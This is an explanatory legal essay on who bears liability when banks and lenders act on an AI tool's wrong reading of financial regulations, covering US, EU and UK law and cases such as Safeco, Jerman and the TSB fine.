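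The lender would have a better chance against a regtech vendor if the contract, or a statement that induced the lender to sign it, described the product's coverage decisions as accurate or lawyer-reviewed. The claim would be for breach of contract or misrepresentation. A promise that the product "supports compliance" would be too vague to help much. The 2023 guidance suggests that banks compare any liability limit with the loss they might suffer. For a rule-reading tool, that comparison should start from the number of loans that depend on an answer rather than the subscription price.

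The lender's best claim would be against a law firm that had signed a letter saying Regulation Z did not apply. To win a malpractice suit, the lender would have to show that a reasonably careful lawyer would have read the definition of a finance charge, that the wrong advice caused the loss, and that it had told the lawyer about the $5 fee. If the letter says "we assume that the loans carry no finance charge", the mistake may be the lender's own.

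The law firm could not easily pass the loss on to the developer, because the developer's terms bind the firm too. The firm carries that risk itself, usually with insurance, and the client's fee partly pays for this. If the letter had cost $5,000, the fee would have been 25 cents for each of the 20,000 loans.

### Forty firms with the same answer

Relying on a shared supplier also creates a risk that many firms will make the same mistake at once, which no single firm can see from its own records. Suppose 40 firms each have a 3% chance of misreading a rule. On average, 1.2 of them will be wrong, whether they work independently or all copy one model's answer. If they work independently, there is about a 30% chance that none is wrong and almost no chance that all 40 are. If they all copy the model, there is a 97% chance that none is wrong and a 3% chance that all 40 are.

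The difference is clearer over 100 rules.

| | Each firm reads independently | All firms copy one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings, on average | 120 | 120 |
| Rules that somebody misreads | About 70 | 3 |
| Firms wrong on such a rule | Usually one or two | 40 |
| Rules on which the firms disagree | About 70 | None |

Supervisors often find errors by comparing firms. If 38 lenders disclose a fee and two do not, an examiner knows to question those two. But if all 40 lenders rely on the same model to interpret 100 rules and it misreads three, comparing them reveals no disagreement, even on those three. If one lender's lawyer reads one of those three rules correctly while the other 39 lenders follow the model, the correct lender is the outlier.

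An error shared by many firms does more damage than one firm's error. If 40 lenders rely on the same model and wrongly omit required disclosures, and each makes 20,000 loans, 800,000 loans lack their disclosures. An examiner who consults the same model may make the same mistake, so supervisors need their own reading of the text before they compare firms. They could also ask each firm which model it used, because agreement between firms that used the same model is weaker evidence that their reading is correct.

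Sharing a model has advantages too. If it gets 1% of rules wrong where firms working alone would get 3% wrong, the average number of errors falls by two-thirds. Once somebody finds a shared error, a supervisor can correct it with one notice. Firms copied each other's interpretations before AI, through trade associations and law firm newsletters, though a newsletter has a named author whom other lawyers can publicly contradict.

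Financial authorities worry about dependence on a few AI suppliers, but mostly for reasons other than the risk that many firms will misread a rule in the same way. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies, listed supplier concentration among AI's main risks to financial stability. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee came closer to the problem of shared misreadings when it warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Its example was mispriced credit, but the same reasoning applies to a misread rule.

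Financial firms rely substantially on outside suppliers for AI. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, the three most common model suppliers made up 44% of those that firms named. Wraight reported that third-party AI accounted for 53% of UK firms' high-materiality systems in the 2026 survey. Anand and colleagues, whose sources were mainly concerned with cyberattacks and rogue agents, reported that by October 2026 regulators thought outside technology providers needed more attention. US regulators were also asking banks whether they used technology developed in China.

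The EU and the UK can directly oversee suppliers that the financial system depends on. The EU's first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including large cloud providers. This oversight is mainly about keeping services running and secure, so it would not reveal that a model misreads the definition of a finance charge.

Buying from a second supplier may not help a firm much either, because two regtech vendors may have built their tools on the same model. The 2023 guidance tells banks to look at a supplier's subcontractors and at dependence on a single provider, so a bank has good reason to ask each vendor which model it uses. According to the Morrison Foerster summary of the OCC's November framework, a bank may also include concentrations in its internal reports on AI.

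Independent human review would do more. Suppose the shared model misreads a rule and the reviewer at each of the 40 firms has a 70% chance of catching the error. About 28 firms would adopt the right reading and 12 the wrong one, and a supervisor comparing them would see that they disagree. If the reviewers only check that the citation is real, all 40 firms would probably keep the error.

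## When a firm is liable for following a wrong reading

A firm that acts on a wrong reading of a rule usually breaks the rule, whether the reading came from an AI tool, a lawyer or its own staff. The source matters only when the legal outcome depends on how careful or honest the firm was. Under some laws, this affects whether the firm is liable at all, while under others it affects only the penalty that a court or agency sets.

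### Four levels of fault

Under strict liability, a firm is liable for breaking a rule regardless of its intention or care. A negligent firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have. A reckless firm ran an unjustifiably high risk of breaking the law, and either knew of the risk or should have known because it was so obvious. A wilful breach, in the narrow sense, is a knowing one. But in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that where a statute makes wilfulness a condition of civil liability, reckless breaches generally count too.

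| Level of fault | Where it applies | Effect of an AI-derived reading |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Borrowers' claims under the Truth in Lending Act | None on liability, but it may affect the size of a class award |
| Negligent | Consumers' claims for actual damage under the Fair Credit Reporting Act | Liability may turn on how well the firm checked the answer |
| Reckless | Statutory damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act; the CFPB's middle penalty tier | Liability or the penalty may turn on how obvious the error was and who had warned the firm |
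| Knowing | The CFPB's top penalty tier; criminal liability under the Truth in Lending Act | An honest belief in the answer can be a defence |

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the use of credit reports, appears twice because it treats negligent and reckless firms differently. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007) explains that a consumer has to prove actual damage if the breach was negligent. If it was reckless, the consumer can claim a sum fixed by statute.

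The CFPB's penalties also rise with fault, though the state of mind of the lender in the running example doesn't affect whether it broke the rule. Congress set the daily maximum at $5,000 for any breach, $25,000 for a reckless one and $1 million for a knowing one, and the amounts have since risen with inflation. If the lender made its 20,000 loans over 50 days, the original limits would total $250,000, $1.25 million and $50 million.

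### What the $5 lender owes its borrowers

A borrower who sues under the Truth in Lending Act does not have to show that the lender was careless. Justia's *15 U.S.C. § 1640* (2019) makes any creditor that fails to give a required disclosure liable for the borrower's actual loss plus an additional sum, which for a loan like this one is twice the finance charge, or $10. A Supreme Court ruling on the same clause, *Koons Buick v. Nigg* (2004), implies that a minimum, now $200, also applies. A borrower who sues alone could therefore recover 40 times the finance charge, plus legal costs.

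Few people will sue over a $5 fee, so a class action is more likely. Class actions have no minimum award, and the additional sum for the whole class can't exceed $1 million or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. A lender worth $15 million would owe at most $150,000, or $7.50 per borrower, on top of actual losses and legal costs. In setting the award, the court considers how many people the failure affected, how persistent it was and to what extent it was intentional. An honest mistake caused by an AI tool could reduce the award, and a log showing that the lender ignored four warnings could increase it.

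Borrowers generally have one year from the breach to sue. A lender that finds the mistake before any borrower complains in writing or sues may be able to escape liability altogether. To do so, it must notify borrowers within 60 days of discovering the error and adjust their accounts so that nobody pays more than the charge "actually disclosed". This lender disclosed no charge, so it would presumably have to refund the full $5 to everyone. A court might also hold that the provision covers only corrections to disclosures the lender did make. But a $100,000 refund could still cost less than being held liable. The 60 days start when the lender discovers the error, so any time a compliance officer then spends rechecking it with the tool counts against the deadline.

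### Malfunction or legal judgment

The Truth in Lending Act also has a defence for honest mistakes. The lender must show that the breach was unintentional and resulted from a genuine error, despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. The defence applies only to private suits and other suits brought under the same part of the Act, so it does not stop a supervisor from using its own powers.

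The Act lists "computer malfunction and programing" as examples of genuine errors but excludes "an error of legal judgment with respect to a person's obligations". A 2026 copy of the US Code on the website PolicyRisk has the same wording. No court appears to have decided whether an AI tool's misreading of a rule is a computer error or an error of legal judgment.

The lender could argue that the $5 error was a malfunction, because a computer made it and nobody at the firm made a legal judgment. Only people made legal judgments when Congress added the exclusion in 1980, so Congress is very unlikely to have considered this case.

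The argument probably fails. The exclusion depends on whether the error concerns the lender's obligations under the Act, as it does here, regardless of who or what made it. Nor did the tool malfunction in the usual sense. It generated plausible text, as designed, but the text was wrong. Someone at the lender then accepted the answer, which was itself a decision about the law. If the argument succeeded, a lender whose staff never opened the regulation might have a defence that is unavailable to a lender whose lawyer misread it.

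Some computer faults are closer to the line.

| What went wrong | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The loan software fails to print a disclosure that the policy requires | Computer malfunction |
| A fault swaps two saved answers, and staff see the one about another product | Probably computer malfunction |
| A damaged index hides the definition of a finance charge, and the tool answers without it | Arguable, but probably legal judgment |
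| The tool has the full text and overlooks "finance charge" | Legal judgment |

In the second row, the tool interpreted the rule correctly, but a technical fault caused it to deliver the wrong answer. In the third, a technical fault led to a wrong legal conclusion that staff could have caught by reading the rule. Even if a court treated both as malfunctions, the lender would have to show that it had reasonable procedures to catch them. That would be hard for a lender that adopted a chatbot's answer as policy without anyone reading the regulation.

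In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a law firm collecting a debt sent a notice wrongly stating that the debtor had to dispute the debt in writing, according to Troutman's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds That FDCPA Bona Fide Error Defense Does Not*. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act has almost the same error defence, but does not expressly exclude errors of legal judgment. The Supreme Court still held, by seven votes to two, that the defence does not cover mistakes about what the Act requires, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jerman v. Carlisle, McNellie, Rini, Kramer & Ulrich LPA*.

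Justice Sotomayor relied partly on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. She also reasoned that procedures to avoid errors are better suited to clerical and factual slips, because legal reasoning is not a mechanical process. A firm might answer that when software does the legal reasoning, the firm can test and monitor it like any other software. That argument doesn't help under the Truth in Lending Act, which expressly excludes legal errors from the defence. It might help a little under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers electronic payments and, in the text on PolicyRisk, has the defence without that exclusion, but a court would probably still follow *Jerman*.

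### Following an official interpretation

A lender is much safer following the CFPB's interpretation of a rule than a lawyer's or an AI tool's. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a lender is not liable for anything it did in good faith that conformed to a CFPB rule or interpretation, even if the CFPB later withdraws it or a court finds it invalid. This protection covers borrowers' claims, agency enforcement and criminal liability.

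An AI-derived reading can fall outside the protection in two ways. The interpretation must come from the CFPB or an official it has authorised, so neither a model's paraphrase nor a guidance letter the model invented counts. The lender must also have done what the interpretation describes. If a lender follows a tool's misreading of a genuine interpretation, it has not acted in conformity with that interpretation, even though it acted in good faith.

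A lender that follows the right passage is equally protected whether the tool or a person found it, but the $5 lender has no such passage to cite.

### An optional fee for faster funding

Suppose the lender drops the compulsory fee. Borrowers can get the $200 in three days for free, or within minutes for an optional $5. The loans still have four instalments, so Regulation Z applies only if the optional fee is a finance charge, and competent lawyers disagree about whether it is.

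The CFPB's most detailed views on such fees concern earned wage access, a service that lets workers draw earned pay before payday. The CFPB has changed these views repeatedly, and its latest opinion in the Federal Register (2025) describes the changes.

| Date | What the CFPB did |
|---|---|
| November 2020 | Stated that free schemes run with an employer were not credit, and left other schemes open |
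| Mid-2024 | Proposed to treat all earned wage access as credit and fees for faster delivery as finance charges |
| January 2025 | Rescinded the 2020 opinion but never adopted the proposal |
| May 2025 | Withdrew both the 2020 opinion and its rescission |
| December 2025 | Formally withdrew the 2024 proposal and concluded that fees for faster delivery are normally not finance charges |

In December 2025 the CFPB reasoned that a provider does not impose a fee on workers who can get the same money free by waiting. It relied on a 2003 Federal Reserve rule about fees for faster credit card delivery and on *Veale v. Citibank* (1996), in which a federal appeals court held that a $21 courier fee was not a finance charge because the borrowers could have avoided it. But the CFPB accepted that a provider may in effect impose the fee by making the free option too hard to choose.

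The CFPB itself argued the opposite in 2024, saying that an optional feature can become a term of the credit once the borrower chooses it. This is somewhat persuasive for a $200 loan, since a person who needs to pay a bill today is buying speed as much as credit. The CFPB now objects that this argument would turn the fee for any feature into a finance charge.

Courts have mostly sided with consumers. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, lists 16 rulings by August 2026 that treated advances from payday apps as credit. Several also treated fees for faster payment as finance charges. Most of the rulings came at an early stage of litigation, when judges ask only whether a claim is plausible. At least five came before the December 2025 opinion, and the CFPB complained that those five relied heavily on its abandoned proposal. In one of the later rulings, according to a note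 in the National Law Review, the court found that the provider plausibly fell outside the opinion because it allegedly assessed credit risk.

The list leaves out a case that the firm mostly won. American Banker's *D.C. appeals court hands favorable ruling to EWA fintech EarnIn* reports that the District of Columbia's highest court upheld the dismissal of most of the local attorney general's claims against EarnIn, an earned wage access provider. Colorado's attorney general has since sued EarnIn under state lending law, according to Pizzolato (2026), *Colorado AG takes on EWA provider EarnIn*.

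A lender that offers instalment loans can't claim the statutory protection for following the December 2025 opinion, because the opinion covers only earned wage access. It can use the opinion's reasoning, but courts are free to reject it. It should check that the opinion is still in effect, since the National Law Review's note refers to it as withdrawn.

An AI tool could easily get this history wrong. If its document store contains the 2024 proposal, it may present as current guidance a view that the CFPB never adopted. Even a tool with every document could reasonably answer either way. The lender might give the disclosures anyway to avoid the argument. That would cost about $10,000, although treating the fee as a finance charge might make other lending laws apply.

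### Reasonable readings and honest beliefs

If the lender treats the optional fee as exempt and a court later disagrees, the lender is liable to its borrowers under the Truth in Lending Act, even if its reading was reasonable. Under a law that makes a firm liable only if it acted recklessly, a reasonable reading can be a complete defence.

*Safeco* is the leading example. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to notify customers when it charges them more because of a credit report. Safeco did not notify new customers because it thought a first price could not be an "increase". The Supreme Court held that it could, but Safeco escaped liability because its reading, though wrong, was not objectively unreasonable (Federal Bar Association, 2007). A reckless reading carries a risk of breaking the law "substantially greater" than that of a merely careless one. The trial court had agreed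 with Safeco's reading, and there was little guidance to the contrary.

By that standard, treating the optional fee as exempt is not reckless, since an appeals court and the CFPB have both given reasons for it. Treating the compulsory fee as exempt is much harder to defend. The lender could argue that it was merely careless in missing half a sentence, but the regulation names loan fees, and a court could well find the risk obvious. The tool's answer adds almost nothing to either argument, because an objective test depends on the text and the published authorities, which don't include a model's answer.

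A purely objective test could, oddly, protect a firm that adopted a chatbot's answer without reading the rule, if its lawyers found a respectable argument for that answer years later. In *Marie Ann Fuges v. Southwest Financial Services* (2012), a credit reporting case, the trial court found no wilful breach because the company's reading was not unreasonable. The appeals court agreed and did not require the company to show that it had held that reading at the time.

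The U.S. Supreme Court has since made this kind of defence riskier, in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023). Pharmacies had told government health programmes that their "usual and customary" prices were their full retail prices, although they often charged customers less. The phrase was arguably ambiguous, but there was evidence that the companies believed it meant the discounted prices. The justices held unanimously that liability under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, even if someone else could have honestly misread the phrase.

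*SuperValu* did not overrule *Safeco*, which concerned a different statute. But the Court said that *Safeco* did not create a purely objective safe harbour. It cited an earlier warning against considering interpretations that the defendant had no reason to know of when it acted.

Where liability depends on what a firm believed, its AI conversations are important evidence. If a compliance officer asked a neutral question, received the answer "Regulation Z does not apply" and believed it, the conversation is some evidence of honesty. An officer who received "probably exempt, but check the definition of a finance charge" and did not check is in a worse position. The Supreme Court described deliberate ignorance as being aware of a substantial risk and intentionally avoiding confirmation. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes probably counts for less than a specific warning, because it appears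 under every answer and gives the officer no information about any particular one.

CashCall, a lender, faced a higher penalty because it ignored a warning. It funded and bought consumer loans made in the name of a company on tribal land. In *CFPB v. CashCall* (2022), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the tribe's law did not apply and that the loans were invalid under the laws of the borrowers' states. On its lawyers' advice, CashCall had stopped lending, but it kept collecting payments. The court found this reckless because the danger was by then "so obvious" that CashCall must have been aware of it (Mayer Brown, 2022).

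The trial court had originally set a lowest-tier penalty of $10,283,886 (U.S. District Court, 2023) and now had to recalculate it. The eventual judgment was $157 million, most of it repayments to borrowers. In September 2026 a judge rejected CashCall's latest attempt to escape it (Law360, *CashCall Loses 'Ill-Conceived' Bid To Undo $157M CFPB Win*). A lender would be taking a similar risk if its AI tool flagged its existing loans as illegal and it kept collecting the fees.

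### The reliance defence

A firm may argue that it should escape or reduce liability because it took advice. US courts word the test differently from one area of law to another, but the argument usually has four premises:

1. The firm gave its adviser all the relevant facts.
2. It asked whether the conduct was legal.
3. The adviser was competent to answer.
4. The firm followed the advice in good faith.

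If all four are true, a court may conclude that the firm was not reckless or dishonest, but the firm has still broken the rule. Even excellent legal advice would not defeat a borrower's claim over the $5 fee, because the Truth in Lending Act's error defence excludes errors of legal judgment, whoever makes them. Courts may reject the argument even where state of mind matters. CashCall's chief executive said that he had relied on counsel, but in a passage quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson, the appeals court said this was "not a valid defense" on the question of the knowledge required for individual liability.

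A firm that used an AI tool can prove surprisingly easily which facts it disclosed, because a saved prompt shows exactly what it told the tool, while a firm and its former lawyer may remember a phone call differently. But a lawyer who hears about a $200 loan with no interest is likely to ask about fees. A tool may simply answer the question it was given, and the defence fails if the employee left out the $5 fee.

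Whether a prompt requests advice on legality depends on its wording. An employee who asks "Does Regulation Z apply to this loan?" is requesting that advice, but one who types "Write a policy for our exempt instalment loans" is not, because the employee has already assumed that the loans are exempt.

Competence is the hardest requirement to meet. Courts have usually looked for a professional with relevant expertise, and in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000) the US Tax Court made this an express condition for taxpayers who rely on an adviser. A general-purpose model has no licence and no professional duty to the client. A firm could instead offer the model's test results, which are rarely required of lawyers, but a score on insurance questions would be little evidence of competence in consumer credit.

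A firm would not be acting in good faith if it kept asking the tool until it got the answer it wanted. Its good faith is also doubtful if it agreed to check the tool's output and then didn't. Relying on a lawyer without rereading the statute is normal, since that is what the client pays for. Relying on a tool without checking its answer is harder to call reasonable when the supplier has told the customer in the contract to evaluate it.

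### What the tax software cases decided

Most of US courts' experience with people who blame software for their mistakes comes from tax cases. A taxpayer who underpays can owe a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. The taxpayer still owes the tax, but can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

Taxpayers who blame their software usually lose. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court observed that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it", and judges have since repeated the line. One did so in a case described in TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects "Geithner Defense"* (2010), finding that no flaw in TurboTax had caused the errors. In *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), a couple blamed TurboTax for a homebuyer credit they had wrongly claimed, and the court again cited *Bunney*. Smalley's *Taxpayer Cannot Blame Software* reports that another taxpayer,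 Bulakites, also lost in 2017.

The exception is Kurt Olsen, who left some interest income off his 2007 return after making a typing mistake in his tax software. In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court judge accepted that an isolated transcription error is consistent with good faith and cancelled the penalty. The ruling was a summary opinion, which does not bind later courts. Marr argues in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* that the ruling was wrong.

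The *Bunney* line of cases does not quite fit AI, because it assumes that correct input produces correct output and that any mistake is therefore the user's. A lender can describe its fee accurately and still receive a wrong answer from a language model. The 2010 ruling even leaves open a defense for a taxpayer who proves that the software was at fault, since the judge relied on the absence of any flaw.

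But a case about a missing decimal point shows how limited that room is. The Busches paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest. They said their software would not accept cents and recorded $2,120,125, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*. The Tax Court still upheld the IRS penalty in February 2022 (Kroh (2022), in *Tax Court Upholds IRS Penalty Over Mistaken Software Entry*). Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* attributes the result to the couple's failure to review their return.

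For an AI-derived reading, the *Busch* result matters more than the *Bunney* maxim. Even if the tool caused the error, a court will ask whether a reasonable review of the result would have revealed it. The court in *Morales* said the most important factor is generally the taxpayer's effort to work out the correct tax, and the $5 lender made no such effort.

### The case for recognising a proven tool

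Suppose a firm's tests show that its AI tool probably misreads no more than 1% of consumer credit rules, while the lawyers the firm can afford misread 3%. If the law excuses reliance on the lawyers but not on the tool, the firm has a reason to choose the lawyers, even though they probably misread at least three times as many rules.

Small firms would benefit most from a change, because they can least afford a lawyer for every question. The defence might also be easier to judge, since the prompts show what the firm disclosed and asked. Mock and Shurtz argue in *The TurboTax Defense* that courts have missed chances to explain when reliance on tax software is justified, and that the Treasury should issue detailed guidelines. A financial supervisor could issue similar guidelines for tools that interpret rules, with conditions on testing, neutral questions and saved logs.

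One reply is that a good average score on test questions is weak evidence that a particular answer is right. The firm chooses the questions, and a new product may raise a question unlike any of them. A supervisor could partly solve this by setting the test itself and keeping the questions secret.

A client can hold a careless lawyer responsible, but an AI tool's supplier has usually excluded most of its liability. A second legal opinion also costs money and leaves a record, while an employee can ask an AI tool again in a new chat within seconds. And if many lenders relied on one approved tool, a single error in it could excuse them all.

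These replies are strong reasons against a defence that cancels liability to customers, but weaker reasons against one that only reduces penalties. Tax law already makes this distinction, since a taxpayer with a good excuse can avoid a penalty but still owes the tax. A supervisor could similarly require the lender to refund its borrowers but not penalise it if the lender had tested the tool, given it all the facts, asked a neutral question and had a competent person read the rule. The tool would then support the reviewer's judgment, and the lender would rarely act on a plain error like the $5 answer.

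### Advice from lawyers and authorities in Europe

EU competition law gives firms less room to rely on a wrong reading than the US cases do. Austrian freight forwarders had coordinated their prices after a law firm advised them that the arrangement was lawful, and an Austrian court had classed it as a minor cartel under national law. In 2013, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (C-681/11) that a company that breaks EU competition law can't escape a fine on the ground that a lawyer's advice or a national competition authority's decision misled it. National authorities may still decide not to impose a fine in exceptional cases, such as under a leniency programme.

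The ruling does not directly govern financial regulation, and companies can be expected to know that they are taking a risk in price-fixing cases. But if a written opinion from specialist lawyers does not prevent a fine, a chatbot's answer is very unlikely to.

In the UK, the FCA is more generous to firms that follow its own publications. Under its penalties policy, it will not take action over behaviour it considers in line with its guidance, or with other material it has published to support its rules, if that material was current at the time. This resembles the US protection for following the CFPB, but it covers only the FCA's own decisions and does not stop customers from suing.

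A firm using an AI tool needs the guidance itself and its date, because guidance the FCA has already replaced gives no protection.

### When the chatbot belongs to the regulator

Government agencies also answer legal questions with automated tools, which the US law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky call automated legal guidance. One example they studied is the Interactive Tax Assistant of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which gives taxpayers an answer based on their responses to a series of questions. They found that these tools often make the law seem simpler than it is, and that users have little protection if they follow a wrong answer. The IRS states that the assistant's answers are not the kind of written advice that entitles taxpayers to have penalties cancelled. Blank and Osofsky point out that this is hardest on people who can't afford a professional adviser, whose advice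 might protect them.

Courts have long been reluctant to hold the US government to mistaken informal advice. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent told farmers in Idaho that their reseeded wheat qualified for insurance. The crop failed, and the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover their losses because the published regulations excluded reseeded wheat.

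Suppose a CFPB chatbot told a lender that Regulation Z does not apply to loans with four instalments. The lender would want to treat this as an official interpretation because it came from the CFPB's own website. The CFPB could reply that nobody with authority had approved the answer and that its only official interpretations are the ones it formally publishes. The CFPB would probably win, unless it had announced in advance that users could rely on the tool.

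The answer would be much more useful for contesting a penalty. An agency would struggle to call a lender reckless for believing the agency's own chatbot if the lender had described the fee and saved the conversation. For full protection, the lender should follow any link to the official interpretation and read it before making a loan.

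## When managers and compliance officers are personally responsible

A firm's wrong reading of a rule can also lead to action against one of its managers. UK regulators require firms to decide in advance which senior person is responsible for each part of the business. The United States has no general system like this, and its agencies usually charge compliance officers only for something worse than an honest mistake about a rule.

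### The UK regime

The UK introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other regulated firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had struggled to hold senior bankers responsible, partly because committees had made many of the decisions. Under the regime, the FCA or PRA must approve the people in the most senior roles, such as the chief executive and, in most firms, the head of compliance. Each has a statement of responsibilities listing what that person answers for. Firms must also certify every year that certain less senior staff are fit for their jobs, and conduct rules apply to almost all staff.

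A regulator can act against a senior manager in two main ways. One is the duty of responsibility, under which it must prove that:

1. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

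Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

The regulator has the burden of proof. Parliament passed a law that would have made senior bankers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but repealed it in 2016 before it took effect. Managers still have good reason to keep records of what they did, because it is hard to answer the regulator's evidence without them.

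The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime has no senior role specifically for AI. The FCA and the PRA think the regime already provides accountability for AI, according to DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update*. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023), which summarises replies to a joint discussion paper, reports that most respondents thought existing governance structures, including the regime, were sufficient to address AI risks.

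### Reasonable steps for an AI-derived reading

Suppose a UK lender omits a disclosure that an FCA rule requires, because its compliance team accepted an AI tool's answer that the rule did not apply. The head of compliance approved the resulting policy but never saw the team's conversation with the tool.

At least three senior managers could be involved. The operations chief bought the tool, the head of compliance approved the policy, and the head of consumer lending runs the business that made the loans. Each may have assumed that one of the others had checked the answer. The FCA can act against more than one of them, so the lender should include responsibility for interpreting rules, including any AI interpretations, in one person's statement of responsibilities.

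In its penalties manual, the FCA asks what a competent manager would have done in the same position at the time, without the benefit of hindsight. It then lists many considerations, four of which the table applies to the head of compliance.

| What the FCA considers | Would help the manager | Would hurt the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Care in weighing the available information | Asked which words of the rule exempt the loans | Approved the policy because it cited a section |
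| Delegation to a competent person, with oversight | Had a consumer credit lawyer check readings and report how many were wrong | Assumed that the technology team had checked the tool |
| Seeking an explanation of anything unclear | Asked which kinds of rule the tool misreads | Accepted "95% accurate" without asking what that measured |
| Acting on signs of a problem | Ordered a recheck after the lawyer found a missed definition | Treated the missed definition as a one-off |

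The delegation factor is the hardest to apply to AI. A manager may delegate work to someone with the right skills and seniority, and is judged partly on that choice. A tool has no seniority and can't accept responsibility, so the delegate is the employee who uses it. If that employee could not have interpreted the rule without the tool, the manager has probably delegated to the wrong person, even if the tool is good.

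### The fine on TSB's former technology chief

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, imposed the best-known UK penalty for relying on a supplier's assurances. In April 2018, TSB moved about 5.2 million customers from a system run by Lloyds, its former owner, to a platform that SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish parent, had built and was to operate. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed. The problems affected all 550 branches, and some lasted for months.

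SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors and considered four of them critical. On 5 April, after Abarca's side had asked for assurance about the platform, SABIS sent him a letter expressing confidence that it would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one critical subcontractor had not yet confirmed it was ready. SABIS's own confirmation and all but one of the others came with caveats about outstanding work. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had critically assessed what its subcontractors told it.

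On 17 April, Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". The board papers did not include the confirmation letter, so the directors could not see that it was partly a statement of SABIS's expectations.

The PRA found that Abarca had breached Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 by relying too heavily on the letter and not making sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after earlier problems with services that were already live. The PRA did not accuse him of dishonesty. It accepted that he believed TSB would not move until it was ready, and that he had been instrumental in postponing an earlier date. But it concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job.

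The fine was £116,600, about 15% of his relevant annual income of £777,357. He settled early, which reduced the fine by 30% to £81,620. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million after a similar discount.

### Assurances about an AI tool

Suppose a regtech vendor writes to a bank that it is "confident" its next release will interpret UK credit rules accurately, and that the developer of the underlying model has reported excellent test results. The head of compliance then tells the board that the tool is reliable. This is close to what Abarca did. In this example, nobody has finished testing the release, the developer is a subcontractor the bank has never dealt with, and the board sees only the head of compliance's conclusion.

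The PRA also found that TSB had to supervise the work of SABIS's subcontractors even though their contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules. A bank that negotiates audit rights over an AI vendor and never uses them would be in a similar position.

Many managers will have even less to rely on than Abarca had. SABIS offered a specific assurance about a specific platform, while AI developers usually tell customers to check the output themselves.

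Abarca's case differs in other ways that favour the manager. He was running one of the bank's largest projects and knew about earlier incidents. A tool that misreads rules may appear reliable for years, because a wrong reading causes no outage. Abarca also settled, so no tribunal has tested the PRA's reasoning.

In the TSB case, Abarca had personally vouched for the supplier. *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the PRA's findings concerned his own assurance to the board, and leaves open whether a senior manager might be liable for failings by more junior staff. Such failings are likely to be the more common problem when firms use AI to interpret rules. A junior officer may ask the AI a question and a colleague may approve its answer, with the senior manager learning of it only when the FCA writes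 to the firm. The TSB case gives little guidance on whether that manager would be liable. The FCA would have to show that a competent manager would have found out how the team was interpreting rules.

### The UK debate over guidance

*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), a report by Parliament's Treasury Committee, criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the guidance was to cover how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* describes the request slightly differently, as guidance on accountability and "the level of assurance expected from senior managers".

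Understanding a system is different from having assurance that it works. Abarca, a career technologist, presumably understood the platform well, but he did not get enough assurance that it was ready. A head of compliance who knows nothing about how language models work might still get good assurance by having a lawyer test the tool on 300 questions. For a tool that interprets rules, guidance on assurance would be much more useful than guidance on understanding the technology.

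Lawyers also asked for clarification, concerned that gaps in the FCA's rules could leave managers liable for AI failings, according to Davidson's *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (2026). On 16 April, the committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA chose to publish examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules.

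*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) followed in July. Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official who was about to leave, led it at the request of the FCA's board and received 140 written submissions. He reports that no firm wanted to change the accountability model, though many were considering how to comply as they automated more work. He sorted uses of AI by the role left to the human and judged how well the senior managers regime works for each. The middle column of the table below adds illustrative examples of using AI to interpret rules.

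| Human role | Example | Mills's view of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | An officer uses the tool to find a rule | Works effectively |
| Collaborator | The officer and the tool work out a reading together | Works effectively |
| Consultant | The tool recommends a reading and a lawyer decides | Works, but people may need to challenge the output effectively |
| Approver | The tool prepares a policy and an officer authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
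| Observer | An agent updates policies and an officer monitors it | Meaningful human control is likely to be hard to prove |

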